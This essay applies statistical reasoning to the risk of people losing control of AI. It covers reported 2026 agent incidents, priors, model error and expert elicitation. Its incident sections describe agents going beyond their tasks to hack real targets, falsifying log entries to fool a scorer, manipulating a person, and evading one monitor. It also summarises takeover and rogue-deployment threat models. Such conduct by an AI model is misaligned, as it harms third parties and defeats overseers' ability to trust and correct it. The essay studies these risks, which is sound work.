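The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest, but this is weak evidence about which models are safer. Anthropic's larger search covered training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, while all of AISI's runs were attempts at a hard hacking challenge. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had a very hard task, an open connection and no filters, and AISI's figure comes closest to that.

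Ten failures in 122 runs is a failure rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. The interval assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and material an earlier one had left. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 2% to 21%.

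The average also hides large differences between the seven models that AISI tested. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. That implies

- 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 21% (interval 10–36%),
- 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%,
- 0 of 44 for the other five models together, which puts their average rate below about 7%.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, where the filters are normally on and users seldom ask for a break-in. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task, though agents sometimes misbehaved without that mistake. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nobody has measured how often ordinary tasks recreate the test conditions. If one in 10,000 did, and the behaviour never occurred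 otherwise, the rate in ordinary use would be about 1 in 120,000. If one in a million did, it would be about 1 in 12 million.

Lack of independence is an even bigger problem in the Hugging Face case. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined in. A count of independent decisions to attack would therefore be much closer to one than to 700.

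### Cases that nobody has reported

The counts also depend on which developers have searched for incidents, because those that haven't searched have nothing to disclose. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January incident went unnoticed until August.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found others. But a search that detects only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). By the same calculation as for the four extinct kinds of human, the data can't exclude a detection rate as low as 47%. The rate for unknown incidents may be lower still, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

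METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader catalogue, includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. In five of them, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none of the 25 did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is encouraging about the known cases, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in such a catalogue, so the lack of such cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. At Hugging Face, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries looked like small tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

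### From a near miss to a catastrophe

The second factor is the probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe. If the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's case count as one incident each, they and Anthropic's four make six between January and July 2026, or about ten a year. If one in 1,000 such incidents led to a permanent loss of control, the risk would be about 1% a year, and if one in 100,000 did, it would be about 0.01%.

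The six incidents barely narrow down the probability that an incident leads to a permanent loss. None of them did, but with so few cases the 95% upper bound is 39%. (The 3/n rule gives 50%, because the approximation is poor when n is this small.) A nuclear analyst would instead examine the barriers that had not failed. For the agents of 2026, the question is whether they could have kept running after people tried to shut them down.

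In an early analysis of this kind, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2024) treated the risk as the probability that AI systems can take over the world, times the probability that they do so with catastrophic results if they can. He compared the language models of the time with six abilities that a takeover might require: improving themselves, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, belongs to the second probability. He found that the models fell well short, mainly because they were bad at planning. In hacking, they were useful tools for people but did not appear able to run operations on their own.

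Those two findings are out of date. In July 2026, agents planned and carried out a break-in over several days, divided up the work and found previously unknown security flaws without human help. AISI's case also involved an attempt to manipulate a real person. None of this amounts to an ability to take over the world, but the gap that reassured Baum has narrowed. There is much less new evidence about dangerous goals, since the agents were still working on tasks people had given them. Baum recommended watching for changes in these characteristics and governing AI more aggressively if warning signs appeared, and by his criteria some now have.

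METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to the question about barriers. It examines whether AI agents inside companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies it covers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. Like Pilditch's network, the report organises the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

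METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. If that is right, an incident in early 2026 was very unlikely to become permanent, whatever the agents were trying to do. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Precursors from one year may therefore be a poor guide to the next, unlike in nuclear power, where reactors change little from year to year.

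The Hugging Face break-in fits METR's assessment reasonably well, though people had launched the agents. OpenAI detected the agents' unauthorised activity after eleven days and was then able to stop it.

The assessment was a pilot and depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have left without METR disclosing it, and METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The word "plausibly" is also hard to turn into a number for the precursor formula.

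### Extrapolating from tests to rarer behaviour

Developers could try to bound the risk by testing instead of waiting for incidents. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, but a bound of one in a million requires three million such tests. Even then, a system that carries out ten million tasks a day could fail ten times a day.

The tests must also resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Even millions of runs without misbehaviour on other exercises would not have put an upper limit on how often misbehaviour would occur in that one.

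Researchers can save effort by measuring how close a model comes to misbehaving, even when it doesn't. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. They fit an extreme-value distribution to the probabilities for the test queries most likely to trigger the behaviour. Engineers use the same kind of curve to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of measurements.

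Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test queries triggers the behaviour once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 10,000 queries triggers it once in 10,000 attempts. A hundredfold increase in queries has halved the number of zeros from eight to four. If each further hundredfold increase halves the zeros again, the most dangerous of a million queries will trigger the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100 million will trigger it once in ten. A developer who tested only 100 queries would almost certainly see nothing, but once the product had enough users, some of them would send queries that often trigger the behaviour.

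Billions of queries are too many to test directly, but Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting for them requires only slightly more extrapolation. The forecast will be wrong if the test queries miss the most dangerous kind, or if users start asking for different things. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast after release, which would catch some of these errors. Researchers can also search deliberately for queries that trigger a behaviour, which can show that the behaviour is possible but not how often users will come across it.

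The extrapolation is harder to trust for rogue AI than for dangerous answers. An agent that works for days faces situations that depend on its own earlier actions and on other agents, so those situations are difficult to sample in advance. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case the curve would describe only its behaviour in tests.

### Warnings or contained failures?

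Even without a rate, the incidents can change a forecaster's estimate of the probability that people will permanently lose control of an AI system by the end of 2035. The update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing these incidents if that hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing them if it is false.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and there is a good case for that. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway. Nobody had told AISI's agents to deceive people. In several of AISI's cases, the outcome depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

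In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently taken the real internet for a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after restarting the models from various points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions as the signs that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Another model had broken off its attack after recognising that its target was real, which Anthropic had at first found encouraging, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident altogether, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

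The case for treating the incidents as contained failures starts with the agents' goals. In Anthropic's incidents, the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, never coordinated and never tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI's agents did not attack AISI's own systems. The developers had also removed the filters that protect released products. Anthropic calculates that those filters would have blocked its three main incidents, and believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

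It is unclear whether newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, versus about 30% for two newer Claude models. But AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The two readings lead to different likelihood ratios. These figures are invented:

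| Reading | Incidents if control will be lost | Incidents if it will not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Contained failure | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |

A ratio nearer the lower figure seems more reasonable, because tests with impossible tasks, open connections and no filters would probably have produced some break-ins even in a world where people keep control. Johnston's simulated warning signal was about equally weak, since a high early reading multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by only 1.3. On the figures for a contained failure, though, a year without incidents would have had a ratio of 10% / 25% = 0.4 and lowered the starting estimate from 10% to about 4%. A forecaster who would have lowered it further after a quiet year should also raise it more after the incidents of 2026.

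The evidence is stronger for a narrower hypothesis, that developers tend to overlook the early stages of a loss of control. Careful developers would seldom learn of a months-old break-in only through another company's disclosure, or resume testing days after their agents had brought down an internal system, as OpenAI did in early July. This evidence is relevant to the later steps of a scenario, which concern whether people can recover.

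The three disclosures should not count as independent pieces of evidence. All three come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and two involve Mythos 5. A forecaster who gave each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them would get 8, which raises a 10% prior to 47%. If the disclosures all reflect the same careless way of testing, the correct combined ratio could be little more than 2.

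## How far the prior decides the answer

The updates for the incidents of 2026 all started from an invented prior of 10%. A long record of events would soon outweigh that prior, but a record without a single permanent loss of control has much less power to do so. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) points out that the prior can strongly influence the result when an event is so rare that the data would typically contain about one case or none.

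### Ten years in which nothing happened

Suppose an analyst counts the past ten years as ten opportunities for a permanent loss of control. She assumes that the risk p was the same in each year, and wants the probability for next year. Because she doesn't know p, her prior has to cover all its possible values, from 0 to 100%. Statisticians often use a beta distribution for this. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as a imaginary years with the event and b imaginary years without it, and neither number has to be whole. After n real years without the event, the probability for next year is

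a / (a + b + n).

Here are three possible priors:

- *Uniform, Beta(1, 1).* All values of p are equally plausible. Laplace used this prior to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.
- *Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½).* Values near 0 and 100% get more weight than those in the middle. The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with p, with the odds or with any other expression of the same risk.
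- *Beta(1, 99).* The analyst expects a risk of about 1% a year, as firmly as if she had already watched 100 years and seen one event.

| Prior | First year, before any record | Next year, after ten years without the event | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1/12 = 8.3% | 48% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.5/11 = 4.5% | 29% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1/110 = 0.9% | 8% |

An analyst with no opinion about the risk still has to choose a prior, because a uniform prior gives different answers depending on which quantity it is uniform over. If all values of the yearly risk are equally plausible, the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first year. If all values of the monthly risk are equally plausible, that chance is 92%. She could also treat each power of ten as equally plausible, so that a yearly risk between 0.1% and 1% gets as much weight as one between 1% and 10%, but then she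 has to choose the lowest risk to include. After ten years without the event, a lower limit of one in a thousand gives a 2.3% chance for the next year, and a limit of one in a million gives 0.8%.

Jeffreys' rule avoids this problem, but it can give different priors for the same ten quiet years, depending on how the data are defined. In Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2*, the rule gives Beta(½, ½) for a yes-or-no trial, but Beta(0, ½) if the data are the number of trials until the event first happens. The second prior has infinite total weight and gives no usable probability until the event has happened.

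The uniform and Jeffreys priors also imply a 50% chance that the yearly risk is above 50%, which hardly anybody believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how such priors can affect an estimate. In its hypothetical example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. An analyst who instead starts from the old agent's rate, and is 95% sure that the new rate is below five times that, gets an upper bound of 0.11% after the 167 patients.

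Even the 3/n rule is not completely neutral between priors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that it agrees with only two of the common "no opinion" priors, one of which is the uniform prior.

A longer record removes some of these differences. After 1,000 years without the event, the uniform prior gives 0.10% and Beta(1, 99) gives 0.09%. The Jeffreys prior still gives half the uniform figure, and will for as long as the event doesn't happen, because it starts with half an imaginary event and the uniform prior starts with one.

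Rogue AI has no predecessor to start from, as radiologists have with the old agent. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had a similar problem in estimating when somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's prior implies a 50% chance of success in 1956, the first year of serious research. Davidson considered that absurd, so he looked at how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded and settled on a first-year probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%, compared with 20% from Laplace's prior.

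No other input affected his result as much, but the definition of an opportunity also mattered. Counting increases in research effort instead of calendar years raised the 4% to 8%, and counting increases in computing power raised it to 15%. His forecasts predate the AI systems of the last few years, but the same choice arises with loss of control. The AI systems of ten years ago could not have permanently escaped human control, so most of the ten years without a loss of control are arguably not evidence. If only the last two count, the uniform prior gives 25% for next year, while Beta(1, 99) still gives about 1%.

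### Why shared evidence need not end a dispute

Suppose one group gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 20% and another gives it 0.12%, as the two sides did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Both groups then see the same evidence, and agree that this evidence is five times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not.

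| Group | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 0.0012 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

Neither group has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. The concerned group's odds are still about 208 times the sceptics', though, as they were before the evidence. The sceptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the 20% at which the concerned group started. The more alarming reading of the 2026 incidents had a ratio of 3, so reaching 20% would take almost five independent sets of such incidents. With the ratio of 1.2 for contained failures, it would take about 30.

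Good news works the same way. If a quiet decade is half as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, observing such a decade lowers the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 11% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.06%.

A single piece of evidence can have a ratio of 208 only if it would be extremely surprising in a safe world, and the sceptics can usually think of a harmless explanation, such as a badly designed test or misread logs. If such explanations alone would produce the evidence 2% of the time in a safe world, the ratio can't be higher than 1/0.02 = 50. A ratio of 50 would raise the sceptics' estimate to only about 6%. Better-designed tests therefore help to settle the dispute, because their results are harder to dismiss, whether good or bad.

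Shared data should eventually bring people's estimates together unless one of them started out certain, but this takes very long for rare events. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, studied how much data a person needs to judge how much likelier one rare event is than another. The expected number of occurrences, which is the number of observations times the event's probability, has to be large enough. If a permanent loss of control had a probability of 0.1% a year, it would take 3,000 years to reach an expected count of even three, and because the loss is permanent, people couldn't observe a second one.

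### Does the mean mislead?

An analyst can treat disagreement over the numbers as uncertainty about the inputs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, does this with a version of Carlsmith's chain. It puts the risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6% if somebody builds AGI.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who gave a probability for each of six steps. Froolow then picked one answer for each step at random, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that "means are misleading".

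The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no signs of other civilisations. Froolow explains it with an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, but an empty sky is not at all surprising, because it had an even chance of happening. The mean is unhelpful because the question is whether any civilisations exist, not how many exist on average.

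A small example shows whether this carries over to AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, both equally likely, and the three values are independent of each other. Among 1,000 worlds of this kind, we would expect:

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Worlds | Risk in each world | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 125 | 72.9% | 91.1 |
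| Two | 375 | 8.1% | 30.4 |
| One | 375 | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| None | 125 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 125 |

Half the worlds have a risk below 1%, so Froolow is right that most cases can be much safer than the mean. But 125 of the 1,000 worlds end in catastrophe, so a person who doesn't know which world she is in faces a risk of 12.5%. The median is 4.5%, halfway between the two middle values. Froolow's headline figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back. Here it would give 3.2%.

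Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a countermeasure certain to prevent it costs 6. Without the countermeasure, the expected loss is 12.5 units, so buying it saves 6.5 on average. Someone using the median or the geometric mean would turn it down. The mean is the right figure for this kind of choice because the simulation averages probabilities of the event itself, which gives the event's overall probability. Alexander's example instead averages a number of civilisations.

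Readers made essentially this objection in the comments on *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The ordinary mean of Froolow's simulation is 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Froolow replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, and that no single figure should replace the whole distribution. There is a case for using geometric means to combine several people's forecasts, but deciding how to act on one's own distribution is a different problem.

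The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Froolow trimmed the extremes, including the lowest tenth of the answers, the figure rose to about 7%. Unlike SaferAI's cyber model, the simulation also combines answers from different people, so it loses the tendency of some respondents to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the same kind of average came to 2.3%. Correlation affects the mean more than it affects this average, as it did with the hard and easy worlds. If all three steps in the example above always had the same value, the mean would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated.

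A deliberately cautious figure can also mislead when it is used instead of the mean. Smith, one of the three statisticians behind the contrast-agent example, had a newborn daughter who tested positive in a screening programme for rare disorders. She was the first baby to do so, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the 3/n rule's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Taking the mean of the distribution that Smith and his colleagues considered reasonable gives a 5% chance. The cautious assumption about the test therefore understated her risk. Similarly, an AI company that assumes a high false-alarm rate for its monitoring system will take a real alarm less seriously.

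### What the spread is good for

In the discussion of the essay, Froolow compares the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some houses have faulty wiring. Suppose a house wired by an electrician called Smith has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. If Smith wired about 18% of the houses, a buyer who doesn't know who wired hers faces a 10% risk, and she should use that figure to decide what to pay for insurance. But she should also find out who did the wiring. If it was Smith, she should replace the wiring or sell the house, and if it wasn't, she can probably do without the expensive insurance.

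The spread is therefore useful if people can learn which case they are in and would act differently once they knew. A survey may not provide such a spread. One reader points out that a 10% risk could be 19% in half of all cases and 1% in the other half, or 99.1% in a tenth of them and 0.1% in the rest. To judge a countermeasure, people also need to separate what they can change from what they can't. Suppose three quarters of the respondents think it will be very hard to make AGI safe. They may believe the difficulty is a fact of nature, or they may expect careless companies to build AGI first, which governments might be able to prevent. The answers would look identical in Froolow's simulation, but people can do much more in the second case.

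### The chance that the model is wrong

All these calculations take the structure of the model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

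Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.59%.

The result is about six times what the model gave, and 85% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A 10% chance of error may sound harsh, but Ord and colleagues describe mistakes at every level, even where the stakes were high and the science was mature:

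- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- *Model.* In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left an important reaction out of their model.
- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anybody knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. The Earth is over a hundred times older.

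Models of rogue AI have no mature science behind them, and ordinary mistakes happen in this field too. For example, the bowtie study's abstract gives the wrong interpretation of the study's severity score.

The allowance for error matters most for very low estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk about whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that destroys the Earth, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that his argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion risk in that case, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, 10²² times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

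Allowing for error in the model will nearly always raise an estimate of 0.1%, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. The same allowance tends to lower a high estimate. If the model had given 60%, the allowance would have reduced the total to 54.5%.

No argument can rule out its own failure, but a second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two models both give 0.1%, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong independently of the other, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, and the total falls to about 0.15%. This works only if the models could fail for different reasons. Two versions of Carlsmith's chain would share most of their weaknesses, so the second would add little.

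The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. The model can't supply it, so it has to come from another prior, what a person would have believed without the model. If the concerned group from the earlier example used its 20%, the total risk would be 2.1%. If the sceptics used their 0.12%, it would be 0.10%. The two totals differ by a factor of about 20, even if both groups accept the same model and the same chance that it is wrong.

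### Four ways to deal with the dependence

The simplest check is to change one input at a time. In the example with three steps, the analyst starts with each step at its average of 0.5, which gives 12.5%. Lowering one step to 0.1 gives 2.5%, and raising it to 0.9 gives 22.5%. This method is easy to understand, but it makes the result look too stable because the other inputs stay at their averages. If the other two steps were at 0.9, moving the third from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the result from 8.1% to 72.9%.

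Changing all three together produces the full range, from 0.1% to 72.9%. In the bowtie study, moving all six threats together gave a range three times as wide as the published interval. However, the extremes may be very unlikely. A global sensitivity analysis therefore draws all the inputs at random from their distributions, including any correlations, and measures how much of the variation in the result each input explains. To do this for one step, the analyst fixes it at each of its values in turn and averages the result over everything else. For each step in the example, the averages are 2.5% and 22.5%, and their variance is 19% of the total variance. Individually, the three steps explain 56% of the total. The other 44% comes from combinations, such as all three steps being high at once, which an analyst who changes one input at a time will miss.

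Both of these checks need a distribution for each input. If people can't agree on one, the analyst can update every prior in a set with the same evidence and report the range of results. After ten years without the event, the three priors at the beginning of this section give probabilities from 0.9% to 8.3% for next year. Davidson's low, central and high sets of assumptions give 1%, 8% and 18% for AGI by 2036. Such a range shows the disagreement, but it is not a confidence interval, because nobody has stated how likely the truth is to lie inside it.

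The range also depends on which priors the analyst allows. A prior with enough weight near zero can make the estimate after a clean record arbitrarily low, so without limits on the priors, the range always starts at zero. Davidson set limits, arguing that a first-year probability for AGI below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. Debating limits like these may be easier than agreeing on a single prior.

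The remaining approach is to calculate which measurement would narrow the range most. Each step's share of the variance, 19% in the example, is also the average reduction the analyst can expect from learning that step's true value. Measuring any one step would move the estimate to either 2.5% or 22.5%. These average to 12.5%, the current estimate, because an analyst who expected the measurement to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already.

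A measurement that narrows the range may still be worthless for a particular decision. Without more information, the analyst buys the countermeasure that costs 6 units and prevents a loss of 100. If she could first measure one step, she would learn whether the risk is 22.5% or 2.5%. She would buy the countermeasure at 22.5% but not at 2.5%, because the expected loss would then be only 2.5 units. If the two results are equally likely, her average cost would fall from 6 to (6 + 2.5) / 2 = 4.25, so the measurement is worth up to 1.75 units. If the countermeasure cost only 2 units, she would buy it at either level of risk, so the measurement would be worth nothing.

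For rogue AI, the best candidates are probably the steps on which people disagree most. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, those were whether people can make such systems safe and whether they can recover if that fails. Froolow's essay points to the same two but is inconsistent about which is more informative. Its summary names the difficulty of making AI safe, while its analysis of the simulated worlds favours whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. Nobody can measure containment directly without such an AI. Researchers can test it on weaker systems, but the value of those tests depends on how well the results carry over to stronger ones, and the analyst needs a prior for that too.

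## How expert judgement is elicited and combined

When an analyst can't get a prior from data, they can ask experts for probabilities through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. The procedure needs structure because the same experts can give very different figures depending on the wording of the question, the format of the answer and what they have just heard from others.

### From recruitment to revised estimates

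Suppose the analyst wants the probability that people permanently lose control of an AI system by the end of 2035. She would go through seven steps:

1. *Choose the experts.* No profession covers the whole question. She needs people who train AI systems, people who defend computer networks and people who have handled emergencies in government.
2. *Define the event.* A judge in 2036 has to be able to say whether it happened. Does one forgotten copy on an old server count, for example? In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. Its research director, the economist Ezra Karger, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team spent about six months on definitions. The one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe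 took three pages.
3. *Train people on probabilities.* Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he mentioned that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she moved to one in 70,000. The answer is around one in 50,000.
4. *Collect private estimates with reasons.* People answer before they hear from each other, so that nobody simply follows the most senior member. The reasons help the analyst notice if somebody has misread the question and estimated the risk of extinction instead.
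5. *Share the reasons.* Leaving out the names makes it easier to judge an argument on its merits.
6. *Collect revisions.* These are private too, because the aim is better estimates and not agreement.
7. *Combine the results.*

Sharing reasons often works badly. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a participant recalls that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten nearly everything about the question. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposes requiring each side to show that it understands the other's argument before replying.

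Experts also have limited patience. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to obtain several thousand conditional probabilities for a Bayesian network on cancer of the oesophagus. When experts marked several answers on the same line, they tended to space the marks to look neat. Asking them to choose between lotteries was far too slow, and many of the lotteries involved situations too rare or unethical to imagine. A large network for rogue AI would probably raise similar problems.

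### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again, repeating the process until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity protects people from a domineering colleague, but the summary can still influence them. An expert who sees that the group's median is 2% may move towards it without having learned anything about AI, making the final agreement seem better informed than it is.

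The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) has two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Experts give their lowest plausible value first, then their highest, then their best estimate, because people who begin with a best estimate tend to set the other two values too close to it. They use the discussion mainly to clarify the question and exchange evidence, and they don't have to agree. The analyst then combines the second-round estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

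Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Here are two invented experts who have each answered 20 test questions:

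| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Calibration score | | 0.62 | 0.0009 |

Calibration here means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Expert B is overconfident, as experts often are. Her ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained 11.

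A second score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can capture the right answer by giving an enormous range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If there were no cutoff and B's score for narrowness were twice A's, B would still get less than 1/300 of A's weight. The analyst then uses the same weights to combine the experts' answers to the question of interest.

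Cooke's weights have mostly outperformed equal weights in comparisons across past studies, although the advantage shrinks when researchers test the weights on questions that were not used to set them. An analyst can also use the methods together by collecting answers with IDEA and weighting them with Cooke's scores.

### Why good test questions are hard to find

A question used to test experts' judgement about rogue AI should require the same kind of judgement as the real question and have an answer that is already known or soon will be. Questions about AI benchmark scores meet the second condition. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was close to the actual result on most of five benchmarks related to AI research. But someone who predicts benchmark scores very well may have no idea whether a capable system would resist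 correction, or whether people could recover if it did.

Morris reports that experts and superforecasters in the tournament who disagreed sharply about existential risks gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions that were supposed to predict those risks. The outcomes of those questions therefore could not show which side was right about the long run.

Unpublished safety tests might work better. Before the UK AI Security Institute released its results, an analyst could have asked experts in how many of the 122 runs the agents would act against real people or organisations (the answer was 10). But she would need many such tests. It takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and rare events require more. Even 300 questions are barely enough to reveal a tenfold error. If an expert gives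 each of 300 independent events a probability of 0.1% and is right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them happens. If the true probability is 1%, that chance is 95%.

Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are rarer still. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but the study doesn't show whether it does so for AI.

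### Who answers, and in what format

The choice of experts can determine a survey's result. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees of a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asking how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continues unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The arguments may have persuaded people to raise their estimates, but the initial median of 50% mostly reflects who attends such an event.

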